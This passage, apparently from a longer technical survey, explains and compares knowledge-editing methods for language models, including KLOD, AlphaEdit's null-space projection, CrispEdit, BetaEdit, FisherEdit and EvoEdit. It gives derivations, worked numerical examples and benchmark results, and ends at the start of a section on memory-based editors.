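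Suppose a model gives Seattle a probability of 90%, Portland 9% and Paris 1%. An edit that raises Paris to 85% could leave Seattle at 13.6% and Portland at 1.4%, which keeps their ratio at ten to one. The cross-entropy loss on Paris would be the same if those two probabilities were swapped. Over thousands of edits to shared weights, such shifts can add up and spread to other prompts.

The proposed remedy, also called KLOD, changes the loss in three ways. It stops raising a target token's probability once it reaches 85%. It also penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens at that position, and changes in the model's predictions within the prompt.

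KLOD raised specificity from 1.9% to 44.8% when training the same matrix in LLaMA-3-8B on the same CounterFact edits, with edit success at 99.7% and general capability at 60.8%. The threshold alone raised specificity only to 2.0%. Most of the gain came from the penalty that preserves the relative probabilities of the other tokens, and without it specificity dropped to 9.2%. The trained weights were the same throughout, so a better choice of location can't explain the improvement.

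With KLOD, generalization fell from 55.8% to 47.4% in LLaMA but rose from 55.2% to 68.1% in Qwen, where specificity also rose from 8.1% to 29.5%. On ZsRE, KLOD kept specificity at around 60% after 150,000 edits, roughly double that of LocFT-BF. On CounterFact, however, more than half of the predictions about neighbouring facts changed after only 3,000 edits.

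## How does null-space projection protect existing knowledge?

KLOD's loss penalizes changes to other answers, and MEMIT's second error term penalizes changes to the values returned for preserved keys. In both cases, the gain on the new facts can still outweigh the penalty. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty by restricting the update to directions orthogonal to all the preserved keys. In the ideal case, the edited matrix returns exactly the old value for every preserved key, no matter how many facts the editor writes.

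### Finding the empty directions

When an edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the output matrix $W$, the value for a key $k$ changes by $\Delta k$, which can be zero even if $\Delta$ is not. For the key (1, 0, 0), the change is zero if the first entry in every row of $\Delta$ is zero, whatever the other entries are. The null space of the preserved keys, which are the columns of $K_0$, contains every vector $u$ such that $u^Tk=0$ for each preserved key $k$. If every row of $\Delta$ is in this null space, the edit doesn't change the value for any preserved key.

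AlphaEdit finds the null space from $K_0K_0^T$, the same product that MEMIT uses. The size of this matrix depends on the length of a key (14,336 entries in LLaMA-3-8B) and not on how many keys the editor samples. For a direction $u$ of length 1,

$$u^TK_0K_0^Tu=\|K_0^Tu\|^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared overlaps between $u$ and all the preserved keys. An eigenvector of $K_0K_0^T$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum above equals the eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has any component in that direction.

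Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in the columns of a matrix $U_0$. The projector is

$$P=U_0U_0^T.$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps the part that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. Every column of $U_0$ is at right angles to every preserved key, so $U_0^TK_0=0$ and therefore $PK_0=0$. For any $\Delta$ at all,

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0+\Delta PK_0=WK_0=V_0.$$

Real keys leave hardly any direction completely empty, because the sample contains far more keys than a key has entries. AlphaEdit therefore builds $U_0$ from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below $10^{-2}$. This makes $\Delta PK_0$ small rather than zero, and *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that the resulting disturbance grows as edits accumulate.

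### From MEMIT's objective to AlphaEdit's update

If we write the update in MEMIT's objective as $\tilde\Delta P$ instead of $\tilde\Delta$, the error on the preserved keys is zero whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is, so that term drops out of the problem. AlphaEdit then adds two other terms:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\tilde\Delta PK_p\|^2+\lambda\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2 .$$

The matrix $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier batches, and the second term penalizes changes to their values. The third term, a ridge term, penalizes large updates in general. Its weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in MEMIT.

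To solve this, set the derivative with respect to $\tilde\Delta$ to zero, with $R=V_1-WK_1$ as before. A projector is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once ($P^T=P$ and $P^2=P$), so

$$(\tilde\Delta PK_1-R)K_1^TP+\tilde\Delta PK_pK_p^TP+\lambda\tilde\Delta P=0 .$$

Now call the whole update $\Delta=\tilde\Delta P$ and collect the terms that contain it:

$$\Delta\,(K_pK_p^TP+K_1K_1^TP+\lambda I)=RK_1^TP,$$

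$$\Delta=RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP+K_1K_1^TP+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the ridge term, the matrix in brackets would have no inverse, because $P$ maps some directions to zero.

The formula protects earlier edits less strictly than it protects the preserved keys. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample, so $P$ does not cover facts added later. Only the penalty on $K_p$ protects those facts, and a new batch of edits can outweigh it.

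### A small example

Suppose the matrix has a single row, so its output is one number. The preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new fact's key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The edit should raise the output for the new key by 1.

The smallest update that does this is (0.6, 0, 0.8), since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. But it also raises the output for the first preserved key, which should not change, by 0.6.

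For these preserved keys, $K_0K_0^T$ has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0, so only the third direction is in the null space. The projector turns the new key into (0, 0, 0.8). To raise the new key's output by 1 using only the third direction, the update must be (0, 0, 1.25), because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. This update leaves the outputs for both preserved keys unchanged.

A ridge weight of 1 shrinks this update. With a single new key and no earlier edits, AlphaEdit's formula becomes $Pk$ divided by $\|Pk\|^2+\lambda$, which is 0.8/(0.64 + 1) = 0.488 in the third entry. The output for the new key rises by 0.488 × 0.8 = 0.39, only 39% of the intended change.

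| Update | Vector | Rise for the new key | Shift for the first preserved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest plain update | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Plain update, projected afterwards | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Exact update within the null space | (0, 0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 |
| The same with a ridge weight of 1 | (0, 0, 0.488) | 0.39 | 0 |

AlphaEdit puts $P$ inside the optimization, so the remaining directions can make up for the ones $P$ removes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* instead describes AlphaEdit as a finished MEMIT update multiplied by $P$. That method, shown in the second row, would also protect the preserved keys, but it would lose 36% of the edit.

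The ridge term weakens the edit less when the key is longer. If the new key were ten times longer, (6, 0, 8), the same ridge weight would still allow 98% of the intended change. AlphaEdit also edits several layers in turn, as MEMIT does, so a later layer can supply part of the change that an earlier layer didn't make.

MEMIT's formula would also give (0, 0, 1.25) here. When no preserved key has a component in a direction, MEMIT can change the weights along it without penalty, so it reaches the same update as AlphaEdit. The methods differ when the new key lies in the span of the preserved keys. For the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), MEMIT's objective gives the update (0.3, 0.4, 0), which achieves half the edit and shifts the two preserved outputs by 0.3 and 0.4. The projector turns this key into (0, 0, 0), so AlphaEdit makes no change and the edit fails. Real keys usually fall between these cases, and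 the more a new key overlaps with the preserved ones, the harder the projection makes the edit.

Projection can also bring two new facts into conflict. The keys (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) are different, but the projector turns both into (0, 0, 0.8). If the first edit needs the output to rise by 1 and the second needs it to fall by 1, an exact second edit would undo the first. With the penalty on earlier edits and no ridge term, AlphaEdit would keep half of the first edit's rise and make half of the second edit's fall. Such conflicts are less extreme in a real model, which has thousands of directions, but all edits still share the same limited space.

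### What AlphaEdit takes over from locate-then-edit

The projection changes only the last step of an edit, the formula that computes new weights from keys and target values. AlphaEdit takes the earlier steps from MEMIT.

The choice of layers comes from MEMIT's traces. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues ended the range at layer 8 because switching off the MLPs at the last subject token had less effect on the traces beyond that layer.

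AlphaEdit still takes its key from the last subject token, so it has no obvious key for a request without a clear subject, such as a change of tone.

The target value also comes from MEMIT's gradient search. The projection can't improve a poor target, and it can't help if the chosen layers have little influence on the answer. Its guarantee covers only the preserved keys, so the edit's success still depends on the target and layers chosen through locate-then-edit.

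### The original experiment

In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on three models that are now old: LLaMA3-8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. They made 2,000 sequential edits in batches of 100 and compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, RECT, plain fine-tuning and PRUNE, which limits the largest components of the accumulated change.

The table shows AlphaEdit's scores in percent. The figures before the arrows are the unedited models' scores as Suresh and Hariharan measured them, and those after the arrows are the original results.

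| Dataset and model | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B | 7.8 → 98.9 | 10.6 → 94.2 | 89.5 → 67.9 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 15.7 → 99.8 | 18.1 → 96.4 | 83.4 → 75.5 |
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 22.1 → 99.5 | 24.5 → 94.0 | 78.1 → 66.4 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA3-8B | 37.0 → 94.5 | 36.3 → 91.1 | 31.9 → 32.6 |
| ZsRE, GPT-J | 27.8 → 99.8 | 27.1 → 96.0 | 27.5 → 28.3 |
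| ZsRE, GPT2-XL | 23.7 → 94.8 | 22.8 → 86.1 | 25.0 → 25.9 |

AlphaEdit did better overall than its competitors in all three models. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) later made sequential CounterFact edits in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and measured edit success of 99.8% for AlphaEdit, 65.0% for fine-tuning, 48.0% for MEMIT, 35.5% for PRUNE and 33.9% for RECT. AlphaEdit also had the highest specificity of the five, at 73.3%, although RECT was close at 70.1%. The researchers attribute most of AlphaEdit's advantage to its ridge term and little to the projection.

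The CounterFact results are weaker on specificity, where LLaMA3-8B lost more than 21 points. This is consistent with the algebra, which covers only the sampled keys and is exact only when their null space is exact. If a neighbouring subject's key has a component in a direction that the update uses, the value for that key changes too.

Suresh and Hariharan reran the official code and came within about two points of every score in the table. They also found that performance declined after around 5,000 edits. They could not reproduce the original consistency score, which measures whether longer texts by the edited model agree with the new fact. For LLaMA3-8B, the original score was 32.4 and theirs was 3.4. The unedited model scored 3.6 in the same rerun, so the difference may come from the scoring rather than the edits.

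### From keys to the curvature of a loss

AlphaEdit tries to keep the values of one matrix fixed, but many changes to those values would never affect the model's answers. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) bases the projection on a measure closer to those answers. It starts from Zhu and colleagues' problem of learning new facts while keeping the loss on everything else nearly constant, and approximates that loss with a capability loss $L_{\text{cap}}$, the model's average prediction error on a sample of Wikipedia text.

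Near the original weights $\theta_0$, and assuming that training has brought this loss to a minimum, the loss rises approximately as

$$L_{\text{cap}}(\theta)-L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^TH(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A small step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue raises the loss sharply, but the weights can move far along one with a tiny eigenvalue and barely raise it. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new answers and, at every step, removes the part of the gradient that points in the highest-curvature directions. The threshold $\gamma$ sets what share of the total curvature these directions account for, so $\gamma=0.9$ blocks enough of them to cover 90%.

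Large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues replace the plain difference in loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order part of the change by definition. The curvature matrix then becomes the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[J^TH_{\hat y}J\right],$$

where $J$ describes how the model's outputs respond to the weights and $H_{\hat y}$ describes how the loss curves as the outputs change.

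The CrispEdit paper proves that, within a single layer, every update in the null space of the preserved keys is also in the null space of $G$. If an update leaves the layer's value unchanged for all the sampled inputs, the model's outputs on them don't change either, so $J$ times the update is zero. The converse doesn't hold. Suppose the matrix in the worked example had a second output that later layers ignored. AlphaEdit would still forbid any change to that output for the preserved keys, whereas CrispEdit would allow it. CrispEdit therefore has at least as much room for new facts as AlphaEdit, and usually more.

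Storing a projector for $G$ is impossible at this scale. For one MLP output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, it would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which builds the curvature of a layer from two much smaller matrices:

$$G\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^T],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^T].$$

The vector $a$ is the input to the layer, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, so each eigenvalue of $G$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ multiplied by one of $S$. CrispEdit expresses the edit's weight gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, zeroes every entry whose eigenvalue product exceeds the cutoff, and converts the result back. An edit can therefore use an input direction that ordinary text uses heavily, as long as it changes the layer's output in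 a direction that hardly affects the predictions.

### Does CrispEdit need keys or a located layer?

CrispEdit trains directly on the tokens of the new answer, so it needs neither a key for the edited subject nor a target value, and it can make edits that have no subject. It still uses preserved keys, because $A$ is an average over the inputs to the MLP output matrix on Wikipedia text, the same kind of statistic as AlphaEdit's $K_0K_0^T$. $S$ adds information about which changes to the output matter.

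Ikram and colleagues state that CrispEdit doesn't require locating specific parameters. It does no tracing, but someone must still choose which layers to edit. Ikram and colleagues train only the MLP output matrices of a few preset layers, 19 to 23 in LLaMA-3-8B and 4 to 6 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Those ranges include the layers that LocFT-BF's sweep selected, which were layer 22 in LLaMA-3-8B and layer 6 in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

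### How well the curvature projection works

The main test used 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Each question appeared once inside a short template that asked for an answer and once on its own. CrispEdit trains on all the edits together, while CrispEdit-Seq receives them in batches of 100. After each batch, CrispEdit-Seq adds the batch's curvature to its running averages, so it can protect earlier edits without storing them.

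The two middle columns show edit success in percent. The last column shows the average score on five general benchmarks, where the unedited model averaged 64.2.

| Dataset and editor | With template | Without template | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| ZsRE, LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 64.1 |
| ZsRE, CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| ZsRE, CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
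| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact, LocFT-BF | 61.1 | 10.9 | 62.4 |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 64.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| WikiBigEdit, LocFT-BF | 50.4 | 16.7 | 64.7 |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 64.1 |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 | 40.8 | 62.9 |

CrispEdit had the highest edit success on all three datasets when the template was present, and it reduced the model's general capability by less than one point. The ZsRE edits took about four minutes with CrispEdit and more than seven hours with AlphaEdit. Without the template, AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact and much better on WikiBigEdit, so CrispEdit's edits seem to depend heavily on how the user phrases the request.

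CrispEdit-Seq is the fairer comparison for AlphaEdit because both applied the edits in sequence. It outperformed AlphaEdit on ZsRE and did worse on the other two datasets, but it kept general capability almost intact on all three.

AlphaEdit loses a lot of capability even though its null space is, in theory, the more restrictive of the two. Ikram and colleagues argue that a strict null space leaves too little room for the edits, so AlphaEdit has to use a loose threshold, which treats directions as empty when they are not. Their proof that AlphaEdit's null space is more restrictive compares exact null spaces, which neither editor uses in practice.

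An ablation on ZsRE gives better evidence that the curvature projection itself helps. Plain fine-tuning reached 46.8% edit success with the template and lowered general capability to 51.2. Adding the projection, with curvature estimated from only 100 text samples, raised these figures to 74.2% and 63.0. Protecting the model also improved the edits, because a damaged model writes poor answers. For example, when asked about the conservation status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, the model edited with plain fine-tuning wrote "endangered species" over and over, and the judge's instructions count repeated answers as wrong.

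Too much protection makes edits less likely to succeed. On ZsRE, raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 lowered edit success from 80.5% to 37.8%, while general capability barely changed.

In a smaller experiment, Ikram and colleagues compared keys with curvature more directly by training an image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Projecting away from high-curvature directions preserved more accuracy on digits than projecting away from the layer inputs alone, at the same accuracy on clothing. The K-FAC approximation did nearly as well as the full curvature matrix.

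CrispEdit kept its advantage at 10,000 ZsRE edits, still reaching 77.4% with the template, but the advantage was weaker in a smaller model. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit reduced average capability from 54.2 to 47.5, while LocFT-BF reduced it only to 50.8.

In a separate test that supplied the correct earlier tokens of each answer, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.4% in the unedited LLaMA model to 55.2% after CrispEdit and 69.1% after AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit harmed the model's general abilities more than CrispEdit did, but it harmed answers about similar subjects less.

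## Is the projection what makes AlphaEdit work?

AlphaEdit's guarantee that edits leave the preserved values unchanged is exact only if the preserved keys don't span the whole key space, and in practice they do. *BetaEdit*, a paper from May 2026, points out that $K_0K_0^T$ normally has full rank, so none of its eigenvalues is zero. If AlphaEdit used only directions with zero eigenvalues, it couldn't edit anything. It instead treats eigenvalues below a threshold as zero, which makes editing possible but lets every edit shift the preserved values slightly.

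### A small leak, repeated

The worked example in the previous section had two preserved keys, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which left the third direction empty. Now add a third preserved key, (1, 0, 0.05), which barely touches that direction:

$$K_0K_0^T=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0.05\\0&1&0\\0.05&0&0.0025\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 2.00, 1 and 0.00125. The last is below AlphaEdit's threshold of 0.01, so the projector allows updates along its eigenvector, roughly (−0.025, 0, 1). An update in this direction must be about (−0.032, 0, 1.274) to raise the output for the new key (0.6, 0, 0.8) by exactly 1. This update lowers the output for the first preserved key by about 0.03 and raises the output for the third by the same amount.

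One such shift is harmless, but if later updates point the same way, the shifts add up. After about 31 of them, the output for a preserved key has moved by 1, as much as an edit is meant to move the output for its own key. The example is simplified, since real keys have thousands of entries, real edits point in many directions, and the ridge term shrinks each update.

*BetaEdit* measures the leak in LLaMA3-8B as

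$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of all updates so far. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. This is less odd than it sounds, because MEMIT still penalizes changes along nearly empty directions and AlphaEdit does not.

### The penalty on earlier edits

If AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT, its large lead over MEMIT needs another explanation. Besides the projector, AlphaEdit has a ridge term and a penalty on changing the values of earlier edits (here called the history term). MEMIT as published has neither, so comparing the published editors tests three changes at once.

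The history term matters a great deal. In one *BetaEdit* test, LLaMA3-8B received 2,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Edit success was 95.6% with the history term and zero without it.

In the paper's main comparison, MEMIT also has the history term. The table shows edit success in percent after 5,000 and 10,000 edits, again made one fact at a time. A zero means the model has broken down.

| Dataset and model | MEMIT with history term | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
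|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B | 87.1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 89.0 → 73.2 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3-4B | 85.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 90.3 → 78.5 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 74.5 → 27.2 | 95.9 → 82.6 | 96.6 → 86.0 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA3-8B | 97.0 → 93.2 | 84.2 → 0 | 97.4 → 96.6 |
| ZsRE, Qwen3-4B | 95.5 → 90.0 | 89.1 → 0 | 96.7 → 92.1 |
| ZsRE, GPT-J | 95.0 → 0 | 96.5 → 88.3 | 98.9 → 92.5 |

In LLaMA3 and Qwen3, MEMIT with the history term outlasted AlphaEdit on both datasets. In GPT-J, AlphaEdit lasted longer, so the projector may help in some models.

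BetaEdit keeps the projector but makes two changes. It restores MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projector so that it also covers the keys of earlier edits. On CounterFact, removing either change brought edit success to zero by 5,000 edits in both LLaMA3 and Qwen3. The penalty's weight also mattered in LLaMA3, where weights of 0 and 10 led to collapse and a weight of 10,000 protected other facts but blocked many edits.

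BetaEdit still harms neighbouring facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, specificity fell from 21.8% to 10.2% in LLaMA3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3, under a strict test that counts only the model's top answer.

### Why protecting old edits protects the rest of the model

It is easy to see why the history term would preserve earlier edits. It also preserves general capability, which is less obvious, and *BetaEdit* offers a theorem to explain it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the update at step $t$. If no two updates pull the weights in opposing directions, then

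$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{\text{with history}}\Big\|<\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{\text{without}}\Big\|.$$

The history term makes each new update avoid directions that earlier edits have used, so the updates overlap less and their sum stays smaller. The theorem is about the size of the weight change. The evidence linking that size to capability comes from experiments, in which models broke down when the change became large.

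Simply making the updates smaller doesn't work as well. Doubling MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys, replacing the keys of past edits with those of random facts, and using RECT each slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but lowered edit success.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, a November 2026 paper that shares three authors with *BetaEdit*, works out how fast the weights can grow. Its simplest case has a single weight, one preserved key and a sequence of edits, with every key equal to 1. Suppose the target change for each edit is 1, regardless of how many edits came before it.

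- Without the history term, every edit adds 1/2 to the weight, which makes 5,000 after 10,000 edits.
- With it, edit number $t$ adds $1/(t+1)$, and the total after 10,000 edits is about 8.8.
- An editor that solves for all the edits jointly changes the weight by $t/(t+1)$ in total, which never reaches 1.

The paper proves the same pattern for full matrices. In the worst case, the size of the weights grows linearly without the history term, logarithmically with it, and by no more than a constant under a joint solution. The proof assumes that the keys and the requested changes stay bounded, which fails when a model is close to collapse. It also assumes that the keys cover every direction to some minimum degree, which rules out an exact null space.

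### Switching the projector off

In the *FisherEdit* paper of October 2026, Yang and colleagues began testing AlphaEdit's projector by examining the matrix $P$ that the default threshold produces in LLaMA-3-8B. They found it almost equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The projector removes only directions whose eigenvalues are above the threshold, and only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions met that condition.

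A few dozen directions could still be important, since ordinary keys use them most. An ablation therefore removed the projector from AlphaEdit and left the ridge weight unchanged. Edit success, generalization and specificity were nearly the same with and without it at most ridge weights.

One of the paper's ablations used a plain ridge penalty with a weight of 0.001 and the history term but no projector, which amounts to AlphaEdit with $P$ switched off. It reached 72.2% specificity in LLaMA, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same ridge weight. Edit success and generalization differed by less than 0.3 points. These are single runs, but AlphaEdit's specificity at its default ridge weight had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three random seeds, so the projector may add two or three points of specificity.

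The ridge weight had a much larger effect, but mainly when it was very small. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on and the scores collapsed, even with the projector in place. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than one point in LLaMA and Olmo-3 and by 1.6 points in Qwen2.5.

To test whether the default projector is too weak, Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but edit success and generalization fell sharply because storing the new facts required some of the removed directions. In the three-key example, a threshold below 0.00125 would remove every direction, and the edit would fail.

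Their own editor, FisherEdit, drops the projector and makes changes to sensitive weights more expensive:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \|\tilde\Delta K_1-R\|^2+\|\tilde\Delta K_p\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\tilde\Delta_{ij}^2 .$$

The number $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to one weight, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. A high value means the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight. CrispEdit's curvature matrix measures something similar, but CrispEdit blocks changes along whole directions, while FisherEdit only penalizes some changes more than others.

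On CounterFact, FisherEdit's average score was higher than AlphaEdit's by 1.1 points with LLaMA, 2.4 with Qwen and 1.4 with Olmo. These gains are modest, but FisherEdit took 18 minutes to prepare, while AlphaEdit took almost 11 hours.

These short tests applied the 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, so the editor updated the weights only ten times, compared with 10,000 times in the longest *BetaEdit* runs. The version without the projector also kept the history term. The ablation shows that the projector adds little when the other two terms are present, but it can't show how much each of those terms contributes to the remaining benefit.

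### What happened when others ran it

In a June 2026 rerun, Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's core scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000 in batches of 100. The table shows edit success on CounterFact in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
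| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

This test only compares the new answer with the old one, so a model whose outputs have become random should score about 50%. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored at that level, and their generalization and specificity scores were also close to 50%.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, since nothing in AlphaEdit would repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. An artifact at 5,000 edits seems more likely to me than a real collapse and repair, 

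because GPT-J declined only gradually on general benchmarks in the same study and kept 95.9% edit success at 5,000 edits in the *BetaEdit* comparison. The damage to LLaMA3-8B looks more solid. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

The rerun also showed that the edited models wrote incoherent text at 2,000 edits, a problem not visible in the main scores. Part of the cause was a text-generation function in the official code that can mishandle longer prompts in a batch. Replacing it with a standard function fixed the unedited models' output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a remaining bug caused this.

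AlphaEdit worked well in some newer models, with 99.8% edit success on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-3B. It failed in Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where edit success was 48.9% and 45.3% on CounterFact and below 1% on ZsRE.

Phi-3 is weak evidence against the method. Before any edit, the model already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probability as answers, so the fault may lie in how the test measures the model's answers. Suresh and Hariharan suspect Phi-3's fused weight matrices, which may cause the code to find the wrong key for the subject. Gemma-2 has an extra normalization step that rescales each MLP's output, so later layers may not receive the value that the edit was meant to store. If these explanations are right, the failures come from the keys and values that AlphaEdit takes over from MEMIT, and a better projector wouldn't help.

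### A projector that follows the edits

The rerun did not include MEMIT, but other researchers have confirmed AlphaEdit's lead over the published version of MEMIT. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 2,000 edits to Llama-3.2-3B, edit success on CounterFact was 99.4% for AlphaEdit and 76.0% for MEMIT. On ZsRE, it was 94.4% for AlphaEdit and zero for MEMIT. The paper also reports a large gap for Qwen2.5-7B, but the MEMIT scores there are identical to those for Llama-3-8B, which suggests a copying mistake.

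AlphaEdit's consistency score in Llama-3.2-3B was 32.9 in their test but 1.8 in the rerun. A gap that large suggests that the setups differed, and makes it less likely that AlphaEdit always makes a model's writing incoherent.

Lyu and colleagues accept the null-space idea and blame AlphaEdit's failures on its fixed projector. EvoEdit starts with the same kind of projector and changes it after every batch. If the batch has keys $K$, the product $PK$ is the part of those keys that lies in the free space. EvoEdit finds perpendicular unit vectors that span this part, discards the very weak ones, puts the rest in the columns of a matrix $Q$, and removes them from the free space:

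$$P\leftarrow P-QQ^T.$$

Later updates can't use those directions, so EvoEdit needs no history term, but this leaves fewer directions for later edits. In the three-key example, the first edit would use up the only free direction and block all later ones. If every edit took one direction in LLaMA-3-8B, 10,000 edits would use about 70% of the 14,336 available. Real edits use fewer because their keys overlap and EvoEdit ignores weak directions.

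Lyu and colleagues prove that if EvoEdit discards nothing, the new projector excludes every earlier key exactly, and they bound the error if it does discard something. EvoEdit therefore protects earlier edits better than AlphaEdit does. But the first projector still depends on a threshold for the preserved keys, so edits can still affect the model's outputs for those keys.

After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, EvoEdit had 98.3% edit success and 63.9% specificity, compared with 66.8% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's edit success is close to the rerun's 69.4%, so two groups found a similar decline in this model. In another test, Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 single edits and then retested the first 100. Accuracy on those had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit.

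*BetaEdit* also supports this conclusion. It added a null-space constraint on earlier edits to MEMIT and two related editors, and all three kept working through 10,000 edits in GPT-J and LLaMA3. Projection does seem useful for protecting earlier edits, which AlphaEdit protects with a penalty instead.

### Ten thousand edits without a projector

Long sequences don't require projection of any kind, however. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* shows how to add facts one by one and still get the weights that MEMIT would produce from all of them in a single batch. The editor keeps two running sums:

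$$A_t=\lambda K_0K_0^T+\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^T,\qquad B_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_ik_i^T .$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of edit $i$, and $r_i$ is the difference between its target value and the value that the original matrix $W_0$ returns. After each edit, the new matrix is

$$W_t=W_0+B_tA_t^{-1}.$$

Each solution starts again from $W_0$, so the editor never adds a correction to an earlier one. It also doesn't need to store the individual facts, because the two sums have a fixed size.

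In Qwen3-8B, this version of MEMIT, which has no projector, still had 91.3% edit success after 10,000 single CounterFact edits. Its MMLU accuracy was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit's objective, which includes the projector, can be solved in the same way, and that version also held up, with 92.5% edit success in LLaMA3 after 10,000 edits.

The method matches batch editing exactly only if the editor computes all keys and targets from the original model and treats each layer separately. MEMIT normally edits its layers in turn, which breaks the exact match, but the method still worked in that setting. After 10,000 edits, edit success was 89.7% with targets from the original model and 93.8% with targets from the current one, compared with 92.1% for batch editing. Rounding errors can do more harm, as in a faster implementation that updates the inverse matrix step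 by step, which reached only 81.2% in the separate-layer test.

There is little support left for the claim that AlphaEdit works because it projects edits away from general knowledge. The projector may add a few points of specificity. GPT-J is the only model where AlphaEdit clearly outlasted a version of MEMIT with the history term, and nobody has explained why GPT-J differs. The ridge term and the history term explain the rest of AlphaEdit's advantage better than the projection does.

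The choice of key matters far more than the projector. *BetaEdit* tests taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. In LLaMA3-8B, with the history term in place, this cut edit success from 96.8% to 54.7% after 300 edits, and from 95.6% to zero after 2,000. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap and the edits interfere with one another. AlphaEdit therefore depends heavily on the token position it inherits from locate-then-edit. This may be because subjects give each fact a distinct key, which would help even if the model stored the fact somewhere else.

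## How do editors that store facts outside the weights work?

AlphaEdit's history term and EvoEdit's shrinking projector both protect earlier edits from later ones. Memory editors avoid this interference by storing each new fact separately from the model's weights, but they have to determine whether a stored fact applies to each question. If the stored fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should change the answer to "Which country is the Space Needle in?" but not to "Who designed the Space Needle?"

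### The parts of SERAC

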